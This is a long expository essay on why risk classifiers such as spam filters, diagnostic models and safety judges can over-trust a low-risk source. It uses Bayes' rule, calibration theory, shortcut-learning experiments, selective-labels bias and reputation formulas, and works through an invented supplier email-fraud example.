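# When risk classifiers trust a low-risk source too far: base-rate priors against contextual evidence

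## Base rates, contextual evidence and when trusting a source becomes an error

A risk classifier scores how likely an item is to be harmful or diseased and acts on the score. Spam filters do this with messages, antivirus programs with files, diagnostic models with scans, and language-model judges with requests to chatbots. Most use both the item's source and contextual evidence. The source is where the item comes from or what familiar kind it belongs to, such as a sender, website, hospital, publisher or known program. Contextual evidence is everything else about the particular item and its circumstances, such as what a message asks for or what a file does when it runs.

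Source information is useful because some senders have almost never sent anything harmful, and a filter that ignored this would show its users too many warnings. But a classifier makes an error when it applies a good record to a case that the record does not fit, and passes a harmful item despite clear signs in the item itself. Evidence about this error is spread across medicine, news classification, computer security and work on language models as safety judges, and no single field has studied it under one name.

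### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A risk classifier turns scores into actions by using a threshold, flagging items at or above it and passing the rest. A miss is a harmful item that it passes, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. With a threshold of 10%, the model put 578 of 894 women at high risk. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one, so the 164 were false alarms. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had a malignant tumour and were therefore misses.

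The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every one that a patient needs. Clinicians from several countries told the ADNEX researchers that anything from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two) could be reasonable. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They assign a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss. If an item is harmful with probability p, the average loss is (1 − p) × c from flagging it and p × (1 − c) from passing it. Flagging has the smaller average loss when p exceeds c, so the best threshold is c.

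That rule holds only for a well-calibrated model, one whose stated risks match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the items it scores at 10% proves harmful. AUC measures only how well the scores rank items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women, yet 23% more of them had malignant tumours than its scores implied. As an extreme case, Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but following the model would then mean advising even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

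If a classifier assumes too little risk for everything from one sender, it scores all of that sender's messages too low, and the harmful ones drop below the threshold. The order of the scores does not change, so an AUC computed on that sender's messages alone is as good as before.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items in a stated group that are actually harmful or diseased. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for medical practice, gives the example of primary open-angle glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. A patient of that age who visits a general eye clinic there has a 2.5% chance of having the disease before any questions or examination, which clinicians call the pre-test probability.

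Evidence then moves the figure, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. It is how many times more common a sign is among harmful items than among harmless ones. If half of all harmful messages contain a certain kind of odd link, and one harmless message in twenty does, the likelihood ratio of the link is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Bayes' rule joins the two quantities most simply in odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless items:

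odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

Business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email account to redirect payments, caused losses of $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). CyberScoop reported that most of that money was sent by wire transfer. To use invented figures, suppose a supplier's account has sent a company 10,000 routine messages, of which 1 was malicious, and 100 requests to change bank details, of which 20 were malicious. The account then sends a new message containing an odd link.

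| Group whose base rate the filter uses | Messages | Malicious | Base rate | Risk after a sign with likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the account | 10,100 | 21 | 0.21% | 2% |
| Routine messages | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Requests to change bank details | 100 | 20 | 20% | 71% |

If the message asks for a change of bank details, the filter should start from odds of 0.25 and multiply by 10, which gives odds of 2.5, or a probability of 71%. A filter that starts from the account's overall record arrives at 2%, so at any threshold from 5% to 40% it would let through a message that it should have stopped. With a threshold of 10%, someone should check every request from this account to change bank details, even if it contains no link, because the base rate alone is 20%.

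Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. A filter that passed every message from the account without checking it would be right 99.8% of the time but miss all 21 malicious messages. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but it was still the most common measure in papers on binary classifiers at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

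### Which group's base rate?

The 2% figure is calculated correctly. The link appears in half of malicious messages and a twentieth of harmless ones, so about 515 of the account's 10,100 messages would contain it, and 10 or 11 of those, or 2%, would be malicious. But about 500 of the 515 are harmless routine mail. Only 14 are requests to change bank details, and 10 of those are malicious. A filter that scored all 515 at 2% would be well calibrated over the account as a whole but badly wrong about the requests. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration for this reason. The strictest requires scores to match frequencies for every combination of features. They call this unachievable in practice and suggest plotting calibration separately for subgroups instead.

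Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups, and its probability can change with the group one places it in. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise under all the main interpretations of probability, though it is often thought to affect only those who define probability as frequency. Machine learning faces it too. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, observe that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically. A narrower group is not always better. If an insurer estimates the chance that Alice will die within a year by comparing her only with people identical to her in every respect, there will be no one to compare her with.

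How narrow the group should be depends on how well its rate is known. Bar-Hillel (1977) notes in passing, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, that a known rate for a more specific group may replace the general one, but that the general rate still counts for something if the specific rate is only an estimate. In the supplier example, the narrow group is large enough to rely on. Twenty malicious requests in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, and the odd link then gives a risk between 60% and 80%, far above 2%. One malicious request in five is also 20%, but five requests are so little evidence that the estimate should move towards the account's overall rate, or the rate for such requests from other suppliers.

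Comparing scores with outcomes can reveal a wrong choice of reference group. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a group if its average score for that group matches the observed frequency, within some tolerance. A filter fails this test if its average score for bank-details requests is 0.21% when 20% of them are malicious. Two reference groups may always remain equally defensible for a single case, but anyone who scores thousands of cases can run the test on each group large enough to measure.

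The table also assumes that the link has a likelihood ratio of 10 in every row. *Likelihood ratios* describes the components of the ratio as immune to prevalence, which is true as long as only the share of diseased people changes. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that the ratio is known to vary with the setting, with earlier tests, and with the age and sex of patients. Likelihood ratios for signs in email vary too. An urgent tone may be rare in routine mail but common in honest requests to change bank details, in which case it is weaker evidence when judging those requests, where the stakes are highest.

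### When a strong prior is right

A source prior is the risk that a classifier assigns to an item because of its source, before weighing anything else about it. A low prior can correctly outweigh real evidence of risk. In the middle row of the table, a routine message with the odd link has a risk of 0.1%, and the filter should pass it at any threshold considered so far. Flagging such messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each malicious one caught. If the message is the one in 10,000 that is malicious, the filter has missed it, but passing it was still the right decision given the evidence, so the miss doesn't prove that the filter trusted the source too much.

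A classifier can trust a low-risk source too far in two ways. First, it can over-generalise, applying the source's base rate to a subgroup, time or setting where that rate does not hold. For example, a supplier's usual base rate does not hold for requests to change bank details, in the weeks after a criminal has taken over the supplier's account, or at a second company to which the supplier sends only payment requests. Second, the classifier can use the right base rate but give the contextual evidence too little weight.

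The two forms overlap. Instead of looking up the rate for bank-details requests, a filter could start with the account's overall rate and treat the type of request as a sign. Twenty of the 21 malicious messages ask for new bank details, against 80 of the 10,079 harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 120. Multiplying the overall odds by 120 gives 0.25, the same as the odds in the narrow group. So it is equivalent to say that the filter that gives this request 2% has chosen the wrong group or that it has ignored very strong evidence. The filter must not count the request type twice, once in the base rate and again as a sign.

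Both faults are easiest to see in a conflict case, where an item's source points one way and its contextual evidence points the other. When the two agree, almost any weighting leads to the same decision.

### Base-rate neglect and its opposite

Readers who know the psychology of judgement may expect the reverse mistake, since the field's best-known finding is that people use base rates too little. In Bar-Hillel's version of the standard problem, 85% of the cabs in a city are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Green. The odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85 before the testimony, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the probability that it was Green is 41%. The median answer among the 52 people Bar-Hillel asked was 80%, the same as the witness's reliability, and only about one in ten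 gave an answer close to 41%.

This is base-rate neglect. Over-reliance on a source is its opposite, and a formula that gives each term its own weight shows the relation:

odds after = (odds before)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Correct reasoning sets both weights to 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) describes over-use of the base rate as a above 1, and notes that over-using the prior and under-using the evidence (b below 1) look the same in behaviour. In the supplier example, if a filter knows the correct 20% base rate but scores the request with the odd link at 44% instead of 71%, either a weight of 0.5 on the evidence or a weight of about 1.83 on the prior would explain the score. A stronger sign, with a likelihood ratio of 100, separates the two explanations. The correct figure is then 96%, but the filter that discounts evidence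 reaches 71% and the filter that inflates the prior reaches 89%.

How much weight people give base rates varies with the problem. Earlier psychologists had reported conservatism, a habit of revising beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Bar-Hillel replied that an experimenter can produce conservatism or its reverse by changing how informative the evidence is relative to the base rate. People also gave more weight to base rates that seemed to be about the specific case. In seven problems that used the cab problem's numbers and were designed to make the base rate and the other evidence look equally relevant, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. We can't infer from these findings how a trained classifier will weigh a source, so that has to be measured on the classifier itself.

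A classifier can also make the opposite error and treat a harmless item as dangerous because items of its kind usually are. Roth and Tolbert discuss a similar human case. The historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, was walking through the club when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black, and few of the members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. His plain clothes therefore had a likelihood ratio of zero for being an attendant, which made the posterior odds zero whatever the prior odds were. The reasoning fails in the same way as when a classifier trusts a low-risk source too far, but the error harms different people. In a risk classifier, it produces false alarms, often for people who have done nothing except resemble a suspect group.

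### How a source prior gets in

The most visible route is a reputation score, which summarises how a sender, website or program has behaved so far. Designers feed it to the classifier along with other inputs, and they can inspect it and change its weight. An allow-list is cruder because it lets anything from a listed source through without a check. This amounts to setting the prior odds of harm to zero, so no likelihood ratio, however large, can raise them.

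Labels can carry a source prior into the training data. To avoid judging articles one by one, a developer may mark everything from reputable publishers as reliable and everything from disreputable ones as false. A model that learns to recognise publishers will then do well both on the training data and on a test set labelled the same way.

Even with the source's name deleted, a model can infer the source from traces in the item, such as the marks a hospital's equipment leaves on a scan, a company's standard email footer or the signature on a program. It can then use the source as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the harm or disease itself.

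A language model may have a prior about a source before it is used as a safety classifier. The names of well-known companies and everyday software appear mostly in harmless contexts in its training text, so the model may rate them as low risk from the start. No one chose this prior, and there is no list of trusted sources from which a developer could remove an entry to correct it.

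## Theory: how training gives each source its own expected risk

A classifier can learn which sources to trust without being given a list. Training adjusts its scores to reduce the average error over past items. If the classifier can recognise an item's source, the quickest way to reduce that error is usually to move the scores for each source towards that source's past rate of harm.

The usual measure of error is the log loss. An item with score p adds −ln p to the loss if it proves harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it proves harmless, so confident mistakes add the most. During training, each item pushes the log-odds of its score up or down by the difference between the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and the score. Take the supplier's account from the previous section, with 21 malicious messages among 10,100. Suppose the filter starts by scoring them all at 50%. The 10,079 harmless messages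 each push down by 0.5 and the 21 malicious ones each push up by 0.5, so the score falls. As it falls, each harmless message pushes less and each malicious one pushes more. The pushes balance when the score reaches 0.21%, the account's base rate, where the upward and downward pushes each total about 21.

Scoring every message from the account at 0.21% risk instead of 50% cuts the account's total loss from 7,001 to 151. If the filter then separated requests for new bank details from routine mail, the total would fall to 60. The first step therefore achieves about 99% of the reduction that the two steps achieve together. If the account makes up 1% of the training data, the second step lowers the average loss across all the data by less than 0.0001.

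Accuracy gives even less reason to take that step. Calling every message safe is 99.8% accurate. Flagging all 100 bank-details requests catches 20 of the 21 malicious messages but lowers accuracy to 99.2%, because 80 of the requests are honest.

### The missing interaction

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, and many classifiers have the same form:

log-odds of harm = general level + source term + content term

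In this additive score, a sign counts for the same amount whoever sent the message. That is correct only if the sign is equally informative for every source. A fuller model adds an interaction term, which depends on source and content together:

log-odds of harm = general level + source term + content term + interaction term

Suppose that for most senders, the odds of harm are five times higher for a bank-details request than for a routine message. For the supplier, they are 2,500 times higher (0.25 against 0.0001). If the supplier is a small part of the training data, an additive filter will learn a factor close to 5 for everyone. To score the supplier correctly, it would need an interaction that adds a further factor of 500. In each row below, the source term takes the value that keeps the account's average score at 0.21%.

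| Interaction term | Routine message | Bank-details request | Request with the odd link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.20% | 1.0% | 9% |
| Half its correct size | 0.10% | 10.5% | 54% |
| Correct | 0.01% | 20% | 71% |

The additive filter's average score for the account is correct, but its scores for the requests are one-twentieth of what they should be. At a threshold of 10%, it passes a request that contains the unusual link, although seven in ten such messages are malicious.

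Designers may leave interactions out because 10,000 senders and 50 signs make 500,000 pairs. Regularisation, a penalty on large terms that keeps a model from fitting noise, shrinks the interactions they include, especially where examples are few. If a supplier has never asked for new bank details, no training message contains that pair, and the penalty holds its interaction term at zero. The model then scores the first such request by adding the separate terms for the supplier and the sign. A deep network can form interactions that nobody listed, but it also needs examples to learn them.

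*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a way to quantify "enough examples". It treats training as compression, where the total length is the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the model. Training favors a more complex model only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model's description. Over the supplier's 10,100 messages, the correct interaction would save about 85 bits. For an account with a tenth of the mail, it would save eight or nine, which might not offset the bits needed to describe the extra term.

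The theory was tested on networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above five, with the digit's colour as an easier clue. The networks used colour when data were scarce and shape when they had more. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the settings tried. More data did not always help. In another version, each image carried a watermark linked to the environment it came from, and with enough images the networks came to prefer the watermark to the digit's shape. The theory compares models that use separate features and does not yet cover interacting features, so applying it to the supplier is an extrapolation.

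### Counting one source several times

A familiar supplier leaves several traces in a message, such as its domain name, its standard footer and the layout of its invoices. These appear together because they have one cause. If 2% of all the company's mail is malicious and the supplier's rate is 0.21%, its traces together divide the odds of harm by about ten. A method that treats three traces as independent evidence divides by ten three times and estimates the risk at about 0.002%. A bank-details request with the odd link should raise the risk from 0.21% to 71%, but starting from 0.002%, it raises the estimate to only about 2.5%.

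Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, makes this independence assumption by design. So does a system that adds up the scores of separate detectors for domain, footer and layout. A model that fits all its terms jointly can avoid the error, because it can make the three terms add up to a single factor of ten. But a common form of regularisation penalises the sum of squared terms, so one term of size w adds w² to the penalty, while three terms of size w/3 add only w²/3 in total. Training therefore shrinks the influence of a source with three traces less than that of a warning sign that appears once.

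Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found a related bias in neural networks. They distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They count repetition as one way to make a feature more available. In generated data with two features, one of which predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, they made the less accurate feature more available by amplifying it. Networks relied on the amplified feature more than an optimal classifier would, and with enough amplification they relied on it more than on the more accurate feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more.

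### Calibration to each group's past

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a general version of the balancing of pushes described above. Ordinary training, with no special constraint, tends to calibrate a model within each group. The proof covers common measures of error, including log loss and squared error. It bounds a group's calibration gap, the average distance between scores and observed frequencies, by the model's excess loss, which is how much worse the model does than the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. For squared error the bound is:

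calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / the group's share of the data)

Excess loss is small when the model is flexible enough, the training data are plentiful, and the features reveal the group at least approximately. Liu and colleagues used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Their scores were close to calibrated by race and gender even when they left those two features out of the model. Calibration worsened when they used fewer features or stronger regularisation.

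The bound offers little protection to rare cases because it loosens as a group's share of the mail shrinks. Bank-details requests are 1% of the supplier's mail. If a filter scores everything from the account at 0.21%, its excess squared error is only 0.0004, but the bound allows a gap of 40 percentage points for these requests. The actual gap is 20 points. The filter still counts as calibrated for the account because, as Liu and colleagues point out, predicting only each group's average meets the definition.

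Calibration to the training data also causes errors when the base rate changes. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied classifiers that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a classifier can use a visible drain as a shortcut. In the training data, 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain. On test images where drains were equally common among healthy and ill patients, a classifier scored patients with a drain too high and those without one too low. Another classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on ill patients with a drain and healthy patients without one. On healthy patients with a drain and ill patients without one, its AUC was 0.23, meaning it usually ranked the healthy patient above the ill one.

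### Equal harm, unequal scores

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually give harmful items from a low-risk source lower scores than harmful items from a high-risk one. Suppose 0.21% of one sender's mail is malicious and 20% of another's, and the only other evidence is whether a message contains an odd link, which is equally informative for both senders. A malicious message then scores 1% on average from the first sender and 42% from the second.

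*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibrated scores generally cannot remove such differences for harmful and harmless items at the same time. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, equal average scores for harmful items across groups, and equal average scores for harmless items across groups. The proof assumes access to the true risk for every combination of features, which real classifiers can only estimate. The paper also proves that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

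Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a simpler proof. Let μ be a source's base rate, f the average score of its harmless items, and m the average amount by which its harmful items score below 1. Calibration makes the average of all scores equal to μ, so:

μ(1 − m) + (1 − μ)f = μ, which gives m = f(1 − μ)/μ

If two sources have different base rates and the same f, they must have different values of m, unless f and m are both zero.

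A low average score for a trusted source's harmful items therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier trusts the source too far. Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration can coexist with one equal-error condition, such as equal m. Their method replaces randomly selected scores in one group with that group's base rate, and they call the result unsatisfactory because it discards information about individuals at random. The theorems apply to scores and need not hold for decisions based on those scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates when a rational third party makes the final decision.

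### Why the easy feature comes first

The order in which a network learns features can also favour the source. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for a shortcut to be learned before the feature that matters:

strength of shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of the real feature

Here α is the share of training items in which the shortcut and the label agree. At 95% agreement the multiplier is 0.9, so the network learns a source cue first unless the content signs are at least nine-tenths as strong. When it learns the source cue first, it initially gives the correct label a probability below 50% in cases where the cue and the label conflict. The theorem covers only very wide networks and a simplified model of data, and it does not specify how to measure "strength". In an experiment with photographs of birds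 on land or water backgrounds, the background's effect on the output settled much sooner than the bird's.

Several results suggest that an early lead can last. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove that linear networks trained on squared error learn the features of larger clusters in the data faster, and that these features keep more influence after training. The second result depends on items varying within each cluster. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines tasks where a stable feature determines the label perfectly, so a shortcut adds no information. Models trained on log loss still relied on the shortcut.

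Networks probably learn interactions later than source terms. According to research summarised in *Position* (2026), they first learn how the averages of features differ between classes, then how features vary together, and then more complex patterns. A source term needs only a difference in averages, while an interaction depends on how source and content vary together. The paper also suggests that networks may favour the most frequent patterns. The training method matters too. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the standard method performed better than a newer one, Muon, when a misleading pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright.

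### Experiments on how reliable a cue is

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each image a texture as a cue, with one texture for each of ten object classes. They varied how often the texture matched the object, which the model had to identify. In one set of experiments, they trained only a final classifier on top of existing, unchanged image models. They tested it on images whose texture matched the object as often as in training, and on conflict cases, where the texture belonged to another class. The table shows averages over ten image representations for handwritten digits and seven for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

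| Texture matches label in training | Digits: accuracy, matched test | Digits: accuracy, conflict cases | Photographs: accuracy, matched test | Photographs: accuracy, conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 11.4% |

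As the texture became more reliable, performance on the ordinary test improved steadily while accuracy on conflict cases fell. Bayes' rule requires part of that fall, since a texture that is right 75% of the time deserves some weight. Unlike Hermann and colleagues, Park and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with an optimal one, so their figures do not show how much of the reliance on texture was excessive.

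They also trained whole networks on the photographs. When textures matched at chance level, accuracy on conflict cases was 30.5%, compared with 8.8% when they matched 75% of the time. One further pass through data with highly predictive textures reduced accuracy from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture in every conflict case. If the same holds for mail filters, a filter trained on balanced data could lose the benefit when its owner updates it on ordinary mail.

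A learned cue can also make a model less accurate if the cue reverses. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models learned to rate image quality with a cue that predicted people's ratings. While the cue held, their rank correlation with those ratings was 0.026 to 0.069 higher than that of counterparts trained with an uninformative cue. When the researchers reversed the cue, every model did worse than its counterpart.

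Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found something closer to a threshold. They trained a language model to answer factual questions, for which web search helps, and mathematical ones, for which it doesn't. Some questions included an irrelevant formatting instruction, and the share of these that were factual varied from 50% to 100% between training runs. They then added the instruction to mathematical problems and measured how much more often the model searched. On one set of problems, the search rate rose by 21.7 percentage points after training at 100%, by 12.1 at 90% and by 11.7 at 80%, but by no more than 2.1 at 70% or below. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain. The model formed such shortcuts only for search, which it had learned to use well, and not for a programming tool, with which it made little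 progress.

When two cues always agree in training, the data cannot determine which one a model will use. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small language models on artificial documents that stated an old value several times and a new value once. The models had to give the current value, which was always the latest and the rarest. All 75 were at least 99.9% accurate. They then edited documents so that the latest value was no longer the rarest. In one setting, three models differed only in their random starting point, yet the share of documents in which they responded as a rarity rule predicts was 10%, 48% and 98%. Likewise, if every message from a trusted sender in the training data is harmless, two filters with the same test score may treat the first harmful message from that sender differently.

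Theory and controlled experiments cannot show how often deployed classifiers fail in this way. The experimenters chose how often cue and label agreed, but in a working filter the agreement differs between senders and changes over time. Liu and colleagues' bound does not give the failure rate either, because it depends on excess loss, which they say cannot in general be determined from data. A filter may learn the interaction well if it has many examples of fraud from trusted accounts, but it has nothing to learn from if it has none. To find out how common each situation is, we need outcomes from real hospitals, publishers and mail systems.

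## Theory: why a good record persists after the risk has changed

A classifier can learn the right base rate for a source and keep using it long after the rate has changed. New outcomes may not correct the estimate, because most harms from a trusted source may never be recorded and a long clean record can outweigh the few that are. Attackers may also move to whichever sources receive the least scrutiny.

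### Harms that nobody records

An organisation often learns that an item was harmful only if someone investigates it. Suppose staff investigate a random one in 1,000 of the trusted supplier's messages. Over 10,100 messages they make about ten checks, and there is a 98% chance that they record none of the 21 attacks.

The filter's estimate of the supplier's risk then depends on how its owner treats unchecked messages. If the owner counts them as harmless, the supplier appears to have more than 10,000 clean dealings. If the owner leaves them out, only the ten clean checks remain, and these are compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 26%.

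*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that counting unchecked cases as harmless is common in medicine. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory tests, so untested patients count as healthy. Researchers usually defend this by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may not work for others. But if clinicians test one group less than its risk warrants, the model underestimates that group's risk, and clinicians who follow the model will keep testing the group too little.

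Under-testing does not always distort a model. Chang and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a model ranks patients equally well in two groups if the same features determine the disease in both and clinicians under-test only the lower-risk group. Similarly, a mail filter that scores only content could learn the signs of fraud from other senders and apply them to the supplier. A filter that also recognises the supplier may instead learn that the supplier's messages are labelled harmless whatever they contain.

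*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the general problem, which arises whenever an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Medical statisticians have a much older name for a closely related problem. They call it verification bias when estimates of a test's accuracy are wrong because only selected patients received the definitive examination, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes.

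Selective labels also make it hard to show that a replacement would be better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company had repayment records for loans that its officers had made and the model would have refused, but no outcomes for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have made. With mail, outcomes are instead missing where the new filter is stricter, for messages that the old one passed unchecked and the new one would flag. These messages could all be malicious or all harmless, so if they make up 2% of the mail, the comparison between the filters is uncertain by 2% of the combined loss from a miss and a false alarm. With a threshold of 10%, that is about ten times the average loss from passing everything the supplier sends.

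One method that recovers part of the missing information is contraction, developed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the cases of the most lenient decision-maker, who leaves the most outcomes to observe, and has the model reject more of them until it is as strict as another decision-maker. The model's failure rate can then be compared with that decision-maker's. The method works only if cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, and it provides no information about cases that even the most lenient one refused. It would not help a company where every analyst ignores the trusted supplier.

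Another approach weights each checked item by one over its chance of being checked, so one recorded attack from the supplier counts as 1,000. The true number of attacks is 21. The estimate is right on average, but it is zero 98% of the time and at least 1,000 otherwise. The method fails altogether for a source on an allow-list, because its items are never checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the standard corrections require every case to have some chance of a label, which is rarely a reasonable assumption because people consistently let through unchecked the cases they find easiest.

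Choosing what to check based on an analyst's hunches creates another problem, because the analyst may have noticed something missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then narrow the answer only to a range, unless one makes stronger assumptions. Auditing trusted items at random avoids this problem.

### When records decide where people look

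*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of what happens when past findings direct future checks. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. The officer finds crime at the area's true rate, and at first the model assumes that only crimes the officer finds are recorded.

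If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of visits settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. With one recorded crime in each area at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say because officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the area with the higher rate eventually receives all the visits.

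In that second case the officer at least ends up in the worse area. The model becomes more troubling if the quiet area gets worse. Suppose the quiet area has one recorded crime and the other has 999, so the quiet area gets one visit in 1,000. If its crime rate then jumps from 10% of visits to 50% while the other area's stays at 11%, the officer would take about seven years on average to record the next crime in the quiet area.

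Victims report crimes whether or not an officer is there, so the record doesn't depend only on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues extended the model to include these reports and used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. On those estimates, the area with the most recorded crime should get 56.7% of visits when paired with the runner-up. It got all of them when the model used only crimes that officers discovered. With reports given equal weight, the formula in the paper puts the area's share at about 60%, so reports remove most of the distortion. But this assumes that reports match the true crime rate in every area. Payment fraud is usually discovered when the real supplier asks for its money, while the theft of a document may never be noticed.

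The model also fits some classifiers better than others. It divides a fixed number of visits, so it resembles a security team with few analysts more than a filter that flags everything above a threshold. It keeps only a count of past crimes, whereas most classifiers also use contextual evidence. A more detailed simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), found a drift in the same direction, with police spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

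Ensign and colleagues' correction discards findings in proportion to how often the officer visits. If 90% of visits go to one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. They tried this on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions, which had varied widely between runs, then varied around the correct ratio. The correction still needs some visits to both areas, for the same reason that weighting fails on an allow-list.

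### The weight of a long record

Even complete records can take a long time to change a score. Many reputation systems use a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online markets. If a source has r clean dealings and s harmful ones, the estimated risk that the next will be harmful is:

risk = (s + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of harmful dealings and 2 to the total gives a source with no history an estimated risk of 50%. After 1,000 harmless dealings, the estimate is 1/1,002, or 0.1%. If the next ten are all harmful, it rises only to 11/1,012, or about 1.1%. A filter that used this estimate with a threshold of 10% would flag the source only after 111 harmful dealings in a row.

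The formula reacts so slowly because the Beta model gives each party a single, fixed probability of behaving well (ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2009). If that were true, ten harmful dealings in a row would be an extraordinary coincidence, and 1.1% would be a sensible estimate. Bayes' rule can also allow for changes in a party's behaviour. Suppose a criminal has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over an account before any given message, and that 0.1% of messages from a normal account are harmful, compared with half of those from a stolen account. After a long clean run, one harmful message puts the probability that a criminal controls the account at about 9%. A second one straight after it raises this to 98%. This calculation requires figures for takeovers, which few organisations know.

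Jøsang and Ismail suggest a simpler remedy, a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With each new dealing, the system multiplies the weight of every earlier one by this factor. With a factor of 0.99, a dealing from 100 steps ago counts for 37% of a new one, and even an endless clean record has a total weight of only 100 new dealings. Ten harmful dealings in a row then lower r from 100 to 90.4 and raise s from 0 to 9.6, which gives a risk of about 10%.

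The table compares three settings. The last column gives the average score and its standard deviation, in percentage points, after 1,000 dealings with an honest but imperfect source whose dealings turn out badly at a constant rate of 2%.

| Forgetting factor | After 1,000 clean dealings | After 1 harmful dealing | After 10 harmful dealings in a row | Source with a steady 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
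| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% ± 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.9% ± 1.0 |
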